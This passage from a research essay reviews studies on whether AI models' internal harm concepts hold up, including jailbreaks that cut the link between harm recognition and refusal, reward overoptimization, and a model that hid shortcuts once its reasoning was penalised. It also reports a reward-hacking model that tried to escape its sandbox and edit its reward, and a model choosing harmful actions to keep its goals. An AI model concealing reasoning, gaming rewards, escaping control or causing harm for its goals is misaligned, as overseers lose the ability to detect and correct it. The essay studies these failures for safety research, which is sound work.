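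Some systems save computation by skipping layers for tokens that seem not to need them, which can have a similar effect. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) measured how this affects safety. On one set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful responses rose from 8.3% for a standard Llama model to 41.7% for a version called FlexiDepth. FlexiDepth skips layers only in the second half of the 32-layer network, so the first sixteen layers process the request as they do in the standard model. Any harm signal they compute is still there, so the damage must arise later. Restoring a skipped layer made responses safer or less safe, depending on the layer.

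The link can fail even after a model seems set to refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track the refusal signal in models that write out their reasoning before answering. In poorly aligned models, the signal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the same separation in the weights. They identified the weights that mattered most for each of four abilities: producing harmful content, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm. The four sets hardly overlapped. The weights for producing harmful content made up at most about one in 100,000 of the model's weights. Setting them to zero sharply reduced harmful answers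 but largely preserved the model's ability to detect harm and explain why a request is harmful.

This is stronger evidence than a difference between directions, because it shows that damage to one ability can leave another intact. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary, not sufficient, since a model left with only those weights collapses. They also found that removing weights related to harm often made models refuse requests that only asked them to explain or classify something harmful. Refusal therefore seems to be a fallback that can occur without a working harm judgement. This suggests one way a model could act well when the concept fails (the chance of which is $r$), although a model that refuses indiscriminately is not much use.

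### Whether the surviving signal is only a correlate

All this assumes that the harm direction represents harm. It might instead track something that usually accompanies harm, such as an alarming topic, while the model's actual judgement of harm fails undetected. This matters for the inheritance argument because, if the surviving signal is only a correlate, some of the apparent link failures could be concept failures.

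The fine-tuning result doesn't distinguish between these readings. Training a model to comply doesn't require it to stop detecting weapons or violence, so a representation that only detects such topics would survive the training just as a concept of harm would.

Further tests by Zhao and colleagues give the sceptic some support. They built a detector from the harm signal and tried it on a moderation dataset unlike its training examples. With the Qwen model, it caught only 20–51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the relevant category, such as 50, raised this to 83–95%. The activations therefore contained useful information that the original direction had missed. But these figures cover only harmful texts, so part of the gain could come from the detector flagging more texts overall, whether harmful or not.

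There may also be no single concept of harm. In the Qwen model, the harm direction for hate and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the harm directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues also used harm directions to try to reverse the model's judgement of hateful and violent requests. The directions for hate and violence and for adult content each worked in 100% of cases, the average of all the categories' directions in 52%, and the direction for political campaigning in 32%.

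The inverted question is the best evidence against the sceptic, but it shows only that the direction influences the model's judgement. Making a request about light switches look like one about violence might also lead the model to call it harmful.

*The Pain Axis* (2026) shows how such results can mislead. Steering a model along a direction associated with pain made it choose a button that deleted a user's poems and family photos 75% of the time, compared with 13% for a random direction of the same length and 0% without steering. The paper does not interpret these choices as a preference for harm, because the steered model named the harmful button whichever question it was asked.

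A better test would use the cases where a model complied despite a high harm score. Researchers could strengthen the harm signal in small steps and record how the chance of refusal changes. If refusal returned, the signal would have a working but weak link to behaviour. If it never returned, either the link is broken in these cases or the signal doesn't influence refusal at all. To tell these apart, researchers could apply the same increase to an ordinary request that the model does refuse. If behaviour changed there but not in the failed case, a broken link would be the more likely explanation. Even a null result would need careful interpretation, because *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found that the effect of a single addition of the harm direction faded before the output.

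### Tying recognition to refusal

If the link is the weak part, strengthening it should make a model safer without teaching it anything new about harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, attempted this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They first measured the two signals in three known jailbreaks, both when the model read the request and while it wrote the answer. The results for Llama were:

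| Jailbreak | Harm signal in the request | Refusal signal in the request | Harm signal in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

DAN looks like a failure of the link. In PAIR the concept failed first, but the model then detected the harm in its own answer and kept writing, so the link failed too. A single harmful answer can therefore involve both failures at different moments. The refusal signal was also active in PAIR, yet the model complied, so activity along this direction, whatever it measures, isn't enough by itself to produce a refusal.

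HARC, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, fine-tunes a model so that both signals are active on harmful requests. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and $m$ is a target value, the main penalty on a harmful request is

$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

On harmless requests, a matching penalty discourages both signals. HARC applies the same scheme to the first 32 tokens of the answer. It also includes ordinary refusal training and penalizes changes to the model's replies to harmless requests.

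Despite the name, this formula doesn't require one signal to cause the other, because each term raises its own signal separately. After training, however, the two directions were more alike in the trained layers and the layers after them, and DAN and PAIR now activated both signals.

Chua and colleagues tested the models on four jailbreaks, and on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that often sound alarming. They also trained models on the same data with refusal practice alone:

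| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama | Refusal practice | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen | Refusal practice | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Refusal practice alone achieved about four-fifths of HARC's reduction in successful jailbreaks for Llama and three-quarters for Qwen. HARC's more distinctive benefit is that the models also refused fewer harmless requests, as one would expect if refusal had come to depend more on harm and less on wording. The penalty for changing harmless replies may explain part of this benefit, since the models given only refusal practice were trained without that penalty. A low jailbreak rate proves little without the refusal rate on harmless requests. Another method in the comparison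 cut successful jailbreaks on Qwen to 1.9%, but the model then refused every request in XSTest.

HARC helped least against CodeAttack, where the harm concept was weakest, reducing the attack's success rate only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC amplifies an existing harm signal and can't create one. Strengthening the concept's link to action therefore helps only up to the point where the concept fails, which is the upper limit in the inheritance argument. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, HARC reduced CodeAttack's success rate from 69% to 24% and that of the other three jailbreaks to below 1%. The larger model may have had a stronger harm signal to amplify, though the jailbreak results alone don't establish this.

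The repaired link between concept and action is fragile, since further training on about 160 harmful examples undid it. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the method.

### From refusing to deciding

Refusal is a narrow behaviour, and an AI that pursues goals also has to weigh values when it chooses what to do. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether internal value concepts affect such choices, using six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, including equality, integrity, courage and curiosity.

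Each value had its own linear probe, trained on the models' explanations of sentences about that value after GPT-4o had rated every word's relevance from 0 to 6. The probes also detected their values in stories that illustrated them and in the reasoning behind decisions. For instance, a probe for curiosity should respond to a story about children who spend hours deciphering a diary from the attic, even if the word "curiosity" never appears.

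Zhang and colleagues next steered the models along the probes' directions. Strengthening a value's direction made models more likely to judge that a story concerned the value and to choose the option that fitted it. Weakening it made both less likely. But steering had no clear effect when models judged whether an abstract description concerned the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors.

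A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the same internal change could shift a probability much more when a decision is close than when the model is already nearly certain. A push that raises a probability from 50% to 73% raises 99.9% only to 99.96%. They had removed stories and decisions on which a model was already nearly certain, whereas almost all the abstract descriptions were clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant.

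BACH-V is good evidence that value directions can influence choices, and so that models have pointers of some kind beyond refusal. But the evidence concerns close decisions, and none of the ten values is harm. It is also unclear whether steering changed what the model favoured or just made it pick the option that mentioned the value. *The Pain Axis* has the same problem.

### Harm that a model recognises and outweighs

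A model can make a harmful choice even when the concept and its link to action both work. It may recognise the harm and weigh it, but give something else more weight. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studied this possibility in Qwen2.5-32B, using conflicts in which the model could preserve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful.

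They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and used its answers to place the goals and harms on separate scales. A single scale agreed with 98% of the comparisons between harms, and its order was broadly sensible, running from short delays to 100 deaths. They then predicted the model's choice in each conflict from the goal's importance $G$ and the harm's severity $H$:

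$$d\approx\alpha+\beta_G\,G+\beta_H\,H$$

Here $d$ is the log-odds of choosing the harmful action, and $\alpha$, $\beta_G$ and $\beta_H$ are constants fitted to the choices. This equation explained over half of the variation in conflicts not used for the fit. More important goals made the model more likely to choose the harmful action, and more severe harms made it less likely to.

Suppose the prospect of severe harm lowers the log-odds of a model choosing a harmful action by 3. If a minor goal raises them by 1, the total is −2 and the model chooses the action about 12% of the time. If an important goal raises them by 4, the total is 1 and the model chooses it about 73% of the time. The model's estimate of the harm is the same in both cases and lowers the log-odds by the same amount.

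A low rate of harmful behaviour can hide a tendency to make harmful decisions, because the rate also depends on how often the model reaches a decision. If only 10% of test runs end in a decision and 60% of those decisions are harmful, the overall rate is 6%. Jaipersaud and Creager found that low rates in simulated office tasks came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, and much less from refusals.

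Only one model was tested, and much of the variation in its choices remains unexplained. But if a model trades harm against its goals in this additive way, an important enough goal could outweigh any harm, however severe. A more accurate concept of harm would help the model estimate the harm better, but would not stop it from causing that harm for such a goal.

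## What happens when a learned concept is maximised

The inheritance argument depends on a hard search for inputs on which a concept fails, but in most experiments on value concepts so far, nobody has done one. In several lines of research, an optimizer does this search by maximising something a network has learned to recognise, and researchers examine the results.

### Images

In the oldest of these experiments, reported in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) adjusted images to raise a classifier's confidence in some class, as Salvatore and colleagues later did. They used networks trained on ImageNet photographs or on handwritten digits, and produced images that the networks classified with 99.99% confidence but that people could not recognise at all, including white static labelled as a lion. One of their methods was an evolutionary algorithm, which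 makes random changes and keeps those that raise the score. It needs no access to the network's internals, so a planner that just tries variations on a plan could find such flaws too.

Adversarial training changes what maximising a class score produces. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) maximised the class scores of adversarially trained classifiers and got realistic images, although the classifiers were trained only to classify. One classifier per dataset was enough for a range of image generation and editing tasks. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) notes that the same procedure makes imperceptible and meaningless changes with an ordinary classifier.

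So maximising a learned concept doesn't have to produce nonsense. The quality of the result depends on how robust the readout is, much as the inheritance argument predicts. But the test was lenient, because the researchers only wanted a picture that looked like a lion. If the goal had been for lions to exist, a convincing picture would not have achieved it.

Part of the trouble with static also comes from the quantity being maximised. For an image $x$, the probability that an ideal classifier gives to "lion" is

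$$P(\text{lion}\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid\text{lion})\,P(\text{lion})}{\sum_k P(x\mid k)\,P(k)}$$

Suppose the only classes are lions and libraries, and they are equally common. If a patch of static has a probability of $10^{-60}$ among photographs of lions and $10^{-70}$ among photographs of libraries, the correct answer is "lion" with near certainty, even though practically no photograph of a lion looks like that. Maximising the score $\log P(\text{lion}\mid x)$ therefore doesn't favour typical lions. Adding $\log P(x)$, which measures how plausible the image is, would change this, because the sum equals $\log P(x\mid\text{lion})$ plus a constant. Image generators that use a classifier for guidance work roughly this way, with the generator supplying the plausibility term. The earlier formula for choosing among plans has the same structure, with past experience in place of the generator.

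### Reward models

People's judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers of chat models often train a reward model to predict them. The reward model learns which of two answers people prefer, and the chat model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The chat model's training therefore maximises a learned concept of a good answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a reward model's score can be raised before the answers get worse. Enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then used an optimizer to raise the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

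They tried two optimizers. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In each case they measured how far the optimized model $\pi$ had moved from the original $\pi_{\text{init}}$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

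which for best-of-$n$ is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement, and $\beta$ describes how much over-optimization reduces it. Both can depend on the proxy's size and training data.

Taking $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for illustration, the best-of-$n$ formula gives these gold scores, in standard deviations above the original model's average:

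| Answers compared | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 0.50 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0 |

The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Beyond it, the proxy's score keeps rising while the answers get worse, until all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted their results up to $n=60{,}000$. The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the range they tested.

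The decline matters because the simplest theory doesn't predict it. If errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, true value keeps rising with the score, as in the earlier arithmetic on selected error. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves rule this out as the whole explanation. Either the errors aren't normally distributed or they are related to the quality of the answer. In the second case, a reward model might learn that longer answers tend to be better and keep rewarding length after the extra words have become padding.

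Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. When the model being optimized had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it gained less from optimization because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable systems exploit a given grader faster, but neither model could reason about how its grader worked, and a more capable one might be able to.

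The usual safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence, which keeps the model close to its starting point. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It halted the model sooner along the same curve but did not improve its answers at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. They also warn against using KL divergence as a general measure of optimization, because reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-$n$ did for the same effect, and a small, well-aimed change to a model can alter its behaviour a great deal.

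Some newer methods train the chat model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in these methods. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. This result favours Shah's claim that strong selection causes trouble wherever it happens in a system over the hope that designers can avoid the problem by leaving out the reward model.

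*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, performance grows, up to constant factors, as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The paper derives this as an upper bound, shows that it is achievable, and reports a close fit ($R^2$ of 97–99%) in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimization gains nothing. Because this limit is logarithmic, developers would have to square the number of comparisons, from 100,000 to 10 billion, to double the useful amount of optimization, and performance would rise by only about 41%.

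### Retraining during the run

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicts that many alignment proposals will fail because their helper models, such as reward models, can be exploited. A common reply is that developers can keep updating the reward model instead of maximising a fixed one. They can train the chat model against it for a while, have people judge the latest answers, retrain the reward model on those judgements and repeat. If the chat model has learned to exploit a flaw, the exploit appears among those answers and people mark it down. The reward model then only has to be accurate for answers like the ones the chat model currently gives, so poor robustness just means that developers need more human data.

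The best-of-$n$ formula shows how much this could help. With the illustrative constants above, optimising against a single reward model can raise the gold score by at most 1.25, while moving a distance of only $d=1$ raises it by 0.8. If retraining restored the same curve each time and the gains added up, five rounds at $d=1$ would raise it by 4. Both assumptions are generous, but even much smaller gains per round could add up to more than 1.25.

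The main disagreement is about how much data this takes. Suppose a reward model's flaws involve combinations of 20 yes-or-no features. About 20 corrections are enough if each one teaches the model about one feature, but about a million are needed if every bad combination has to be corrected separately. Defenders of retraining point out that current methods already work with practical amounts of data and that larger models tend to need less. Sceptics answer that this may be because training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. Training it to do something no person can do would take much longer, and the chat model might find new exploits faster than people can correct them. Adversarial training of image classifiers is a discouraging precedent, since it also corrects flaws as they turn up and has never removed them all.

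Retraining also relies on people recognising exploits. If a person rates a bad answer highly, as the reward model did, the new data reinforce the flaw. The reply also covers only training. Once a system is in use and plans using its own concept of harm, it gets corrections only if someone keeps checking its plans.

Even a flaw that developers later correct might have a lasting effect on the model, because the model has already earned rewards for exploiting it. According to the Japanese news site ITmedia (2026), Anthropic reviewed its reinforcement learning tasks and found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It then deliberately trained a test model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to escape from its isolated environment, attack other systems and alter its own reward function. It had not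 behaved this way to a comparable degree before the training.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes what appears to be the same model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, and reports that the damage was limited. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot, or to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. It did such things only when the prompt said it would be graded and the grader was plainly visible. Given the refusals, its concept of harm presumably still worked in the graded cases, but the prospect of a grade overrode it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a less reassuring result from an experiment modelled on an earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The experiment used programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests run, and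 found some misbehaviour beyond cheating.

### Probes as rewards

A reward model is a separate network that learns what people prefer. Developers can instead base the reward on a concept the model already has, by training a probe on the model's activations and rewarding the model when the probe gives a high reading. This is close to deliberately giving the model a goal that refers to one of its own concepts. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods that draw rewards from hidden states. The interpretability company Goodfire has run the most detailed test so far.

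Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, in Gemma 3 12B. They took questions from a set of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled the claims in the model's answers as supported or not, and they trained the probes to predict these labels. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each one is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, and writes a response. Two more probes, one for withdrawals and one for corrections, score the response. The original model also scores it for clarity and relevance. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the original model's scores, so gibberish that scores well on the probe still gets little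 reward.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the response. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by writing text that makes the frozen copy register a successful correction, not by changing its own activations.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Training contributed 10 percentage points directly, because the trained model made fewer false claims unprompted. The corrections themselves contributed 13 points. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which seemed to make the model more careful in the rest of the answer. Much of the improvement didn't depend on maximising a probe. When Prasad and colleagues gave the untrained model the same monitoring and inserted its corrections, it did about as well as the trained model without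 insertion, which had 31% fewer hallucinations than the original.

Unlike with reward models, true quality did not fall as the probe's score rose. The share of flagged claims that the model fixed or withdrew, as judged by Gemini, went up throughout training. Prasad and colleagues also generated up to 256 responses to each false claim and kept the one the probes scored highest. The success rate kept rising with the number of responses, and at 256 it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma's own written ratings were used to choose among the same responses. The model had not simply become evasive, since its answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average after training, compared with 63.6 before.

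The search was mild, though. Best-of-256 amounts to a KL divergence of about 4.5, and in the illustrative table above the gold score is still rising at that point. Training lasted only 360 steps. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and the final evaluation, so any mistake it makes consistently would count as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this.

They also tested the probes on the trained model's own activations, and the success rates were essentially the same as with the frozen copy. This shows that training had not distorted the representation the probes read. It is weaker evidence that the probes would withstand attack, because training did not reward the model for altering those activations.

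*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) makes the same choice in a system whose agents answer questions from retrieved documents. A critic computes the reward from the size of the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and stays frozen while the agents learn. Freezing the readout in both designs prevents it from drifting but gives up the protection of retraining, so if the model finds text that the readout scores wrongly, the flaw remains for the rest of the run. Prasad and colleagues found that learning to be accurate was easier for their model than evading the probe, but they acknowledge that this could change with more optimization.

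### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google disclosed a case in which evading a penalty was easier than changing the penalised behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that penalised shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and produced no released model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them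 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. So the model probably still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used fewer of the telltale words. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed about the same throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline.

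A small calculation shows why training would go this way. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time and earns 1 when it does, a shortcut always earns 1, and the penalty for a detected shortcut is 0.8. The grader always detects a shortcut that the reasoning mentions and detects a silent one with probability $q$. The average rewards are then

$$\text{honest: } 0.4,\qquad \text{open shortcut: } 0.2,\qquad \text{silent shortcut: } 1-0.8q$$

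If $q$ is 0.1, the silent shortcut earns 0.92 and training favours it. Training favours honest work only if $q$ exceeds 0.75. Without the penalty the model would take shortcuts openly, so a penalty based on a weak detector mainly teaches it to take them silently.

Nothing in the reward for Goodfire's model favoured false claims, so the probe was the main source of pressure, and the most direct way to satisfy it was to correct the error. In Google's run, by contrast, the task kept rewarding the shortcuts while the penalty discouraged them, and the optimizer found inputs on which the shortcuts earned the reward but avoided the penalty. FAR AI's 2025 work on lie detectors likewise found that training against a detector can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on how developers set up the training.

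An AI's harm concept will often play the same role as Google's penalty, since it has to restrain plans that look attractive for other reasons. A concept that works well as the only training target may therefore fail when it has to compete with another reward.

The penalised readout in Google's case, though, was a grader's reading of text, not a concept inside the model. The experiment shows that training can separate a readout from the behaviour it stands for, even in a small run. It doesn't show what happened to the model's own concept of cheating, and the model may have represented its silent shortcuts as cheating all along.

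Google's response is to keep such readings out of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidents of this kind at Anthropic also, and warns that later models could partly inherit the habit of concealment if developers start training them on the affected models' reasoning.

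## Comparison cases: Go programs and people

Most of the experiments so far needed a person or another model to decide when a learned concept had failed. In the board game Go, the rules determine who has won. The best Go programs also play far better than any person, so researchers can use them to test whether concepts become robust once a system is capable enough. People are the other natural comparison because developers want AI systems to learn human concepts of harm and honesty, which even people apply imperfectly.

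### A superhuman program that loses to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo, a superhuman Go program that anyone can download, combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position, and the search uses both to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed any weakness that was easy to find.

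In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started from random weights and repeatedly played frozen copies of KataGo, moving on to stronger versions as it improved. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how it won. The adversary secured one corner, left some stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory and passed its turn. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that KataGo had won, but under the computer rules used, the stray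 stones stopped the territory around them from counting. A hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing too early defeated this attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It also beat the unpatched program, at every level of search they tried:

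| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on good home hardware. The last two figures come from only 50 games each.

The adversary is not a strong player. *Human games* reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly, although the adversary had wrongly modelled him as a version of KataGo. His co-author Kellin Pelrine, a much stronger amateur, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

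With no further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Gleave and colleagues point out that even the world's best players would struggle to win 1%. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero with the ring attack, and others have used it against several more programs.

### A faulty count of liberties

In the games it loses this way, KataGo typically gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested a cause in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, and was more than 70% confident that it was broadly right. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from the points around it. To count a group's liberties, such a network could pass running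 totals from stone to stone. If stone $i$ touches $\ell_i$ liberties, its message to a neighbouring stone $j$ would be

$$m_{i\to j}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\ne j} m_{k\to i}$$

where $k$ runs over the other stones of the group next to $i$. In a group shaped like a line or a tree, every stone ends up with the right total, provided that no liberty touches two stones. In a ring, the messages keep circulating. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has three liberties. After 40 rounds of passing, the messages in each direction have gone round twice, so a stone with no liberties of its own receives a count of 6 from each side, or 12 in total. A group with twelve liberties looks safe, whereas one with three may be about to die.

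Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring in a position but kept its other tactical features. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed only by the stone that completed the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 and differed sharply in a few channels at layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. This is good evidence that a particular internal representation causes the misjudgement, though nobody has found the double counting itself.

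*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts the result against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Liberties are about as clear as a concept can be, yet KataGo seems to have learned a near copy that agrees with the real one in almost all normal play. Wu thinks that two simple concepts were available. The faulty one is easier to compute because, unlike the correct one, it doesn't require a record of the stones already counted. Large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary games, so the data barely distinguish the two concepts. The natural latents theorem allows for this, since it bounds only the average disagreement between learners. But the case shows that disagreement on rare inputs can be large enough to let a novice-level opponent win.

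### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to protect a Go program from attack. They expected Go to be a favourable case because an attacker can choose only among legal moves and people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring attack.

KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence in December 2022, when they started some of the program's practice games (0.08% at first) from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks that had been trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. For their second defence, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced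 the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The results below are from their study, except for the 27% figure, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's account of the same work.

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
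| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
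| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network even receives input marking the forbidden moves.

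Each round of training worked well against the attack it targeted. With enough search, the defended program beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time. But it kept losing to rings with a different size, position or interior, which a person would see as the same trick. This bears on the earlier disagreement about whether developers can fix a reward model by retraining it during the run. If corrections generalised well, training on a few kinds of ring should have been enough, but in Go they generalised poorly, as the sceptics feared.

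The defences did make the program harder to attack. The separately trained adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence at 512 visits, using less than 5% of that program's training compute, but it made almost no progress at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might yet produce a robust program. The main obstacle is the computing power needed to find those attacks, which in the nine rounds was 18 times what the defences took.

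The transformer's failure complicates Wu's explanation. If the problem came only from passing messages between neighbouring points, the transformer should have avoided it, because it doesn't have that restriction. The transformer was a weaker player that needed 32,768 visits to reach top human level, and a deeper one might do better. Even so, the scarcity of large rings in the training games now looks like the more important half of his explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same weaknesses. Wu, quoted by Scientific American, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

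### From brittle skill to brittle values

Gleave and colleagues conclude that capable systems often learn non-robust representations, and they worry about AI systems that supervise others. They don't claim that an AI's values would break as KataGo's judgement did, but there is a simple argument that they would. An AI would learn a concept of harm through the same kind of training, and in the same kind of network, as KataGo learned which groups are safe. Harm also looks harder to learn. KataGo could generate as many practice games as it needed, each with a correct result, whereas labels for harm are expensive and people dispute them.

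One reason to expect a language model's concept of harm to be less brittle than KataGo's concepts of Go is that it is learned from other people's data. KataGo trained on games against itself, so its data lacked positions that its own play didn't produce. Language models learn about harm from text by millions of people, who don't share the model's blind spots.

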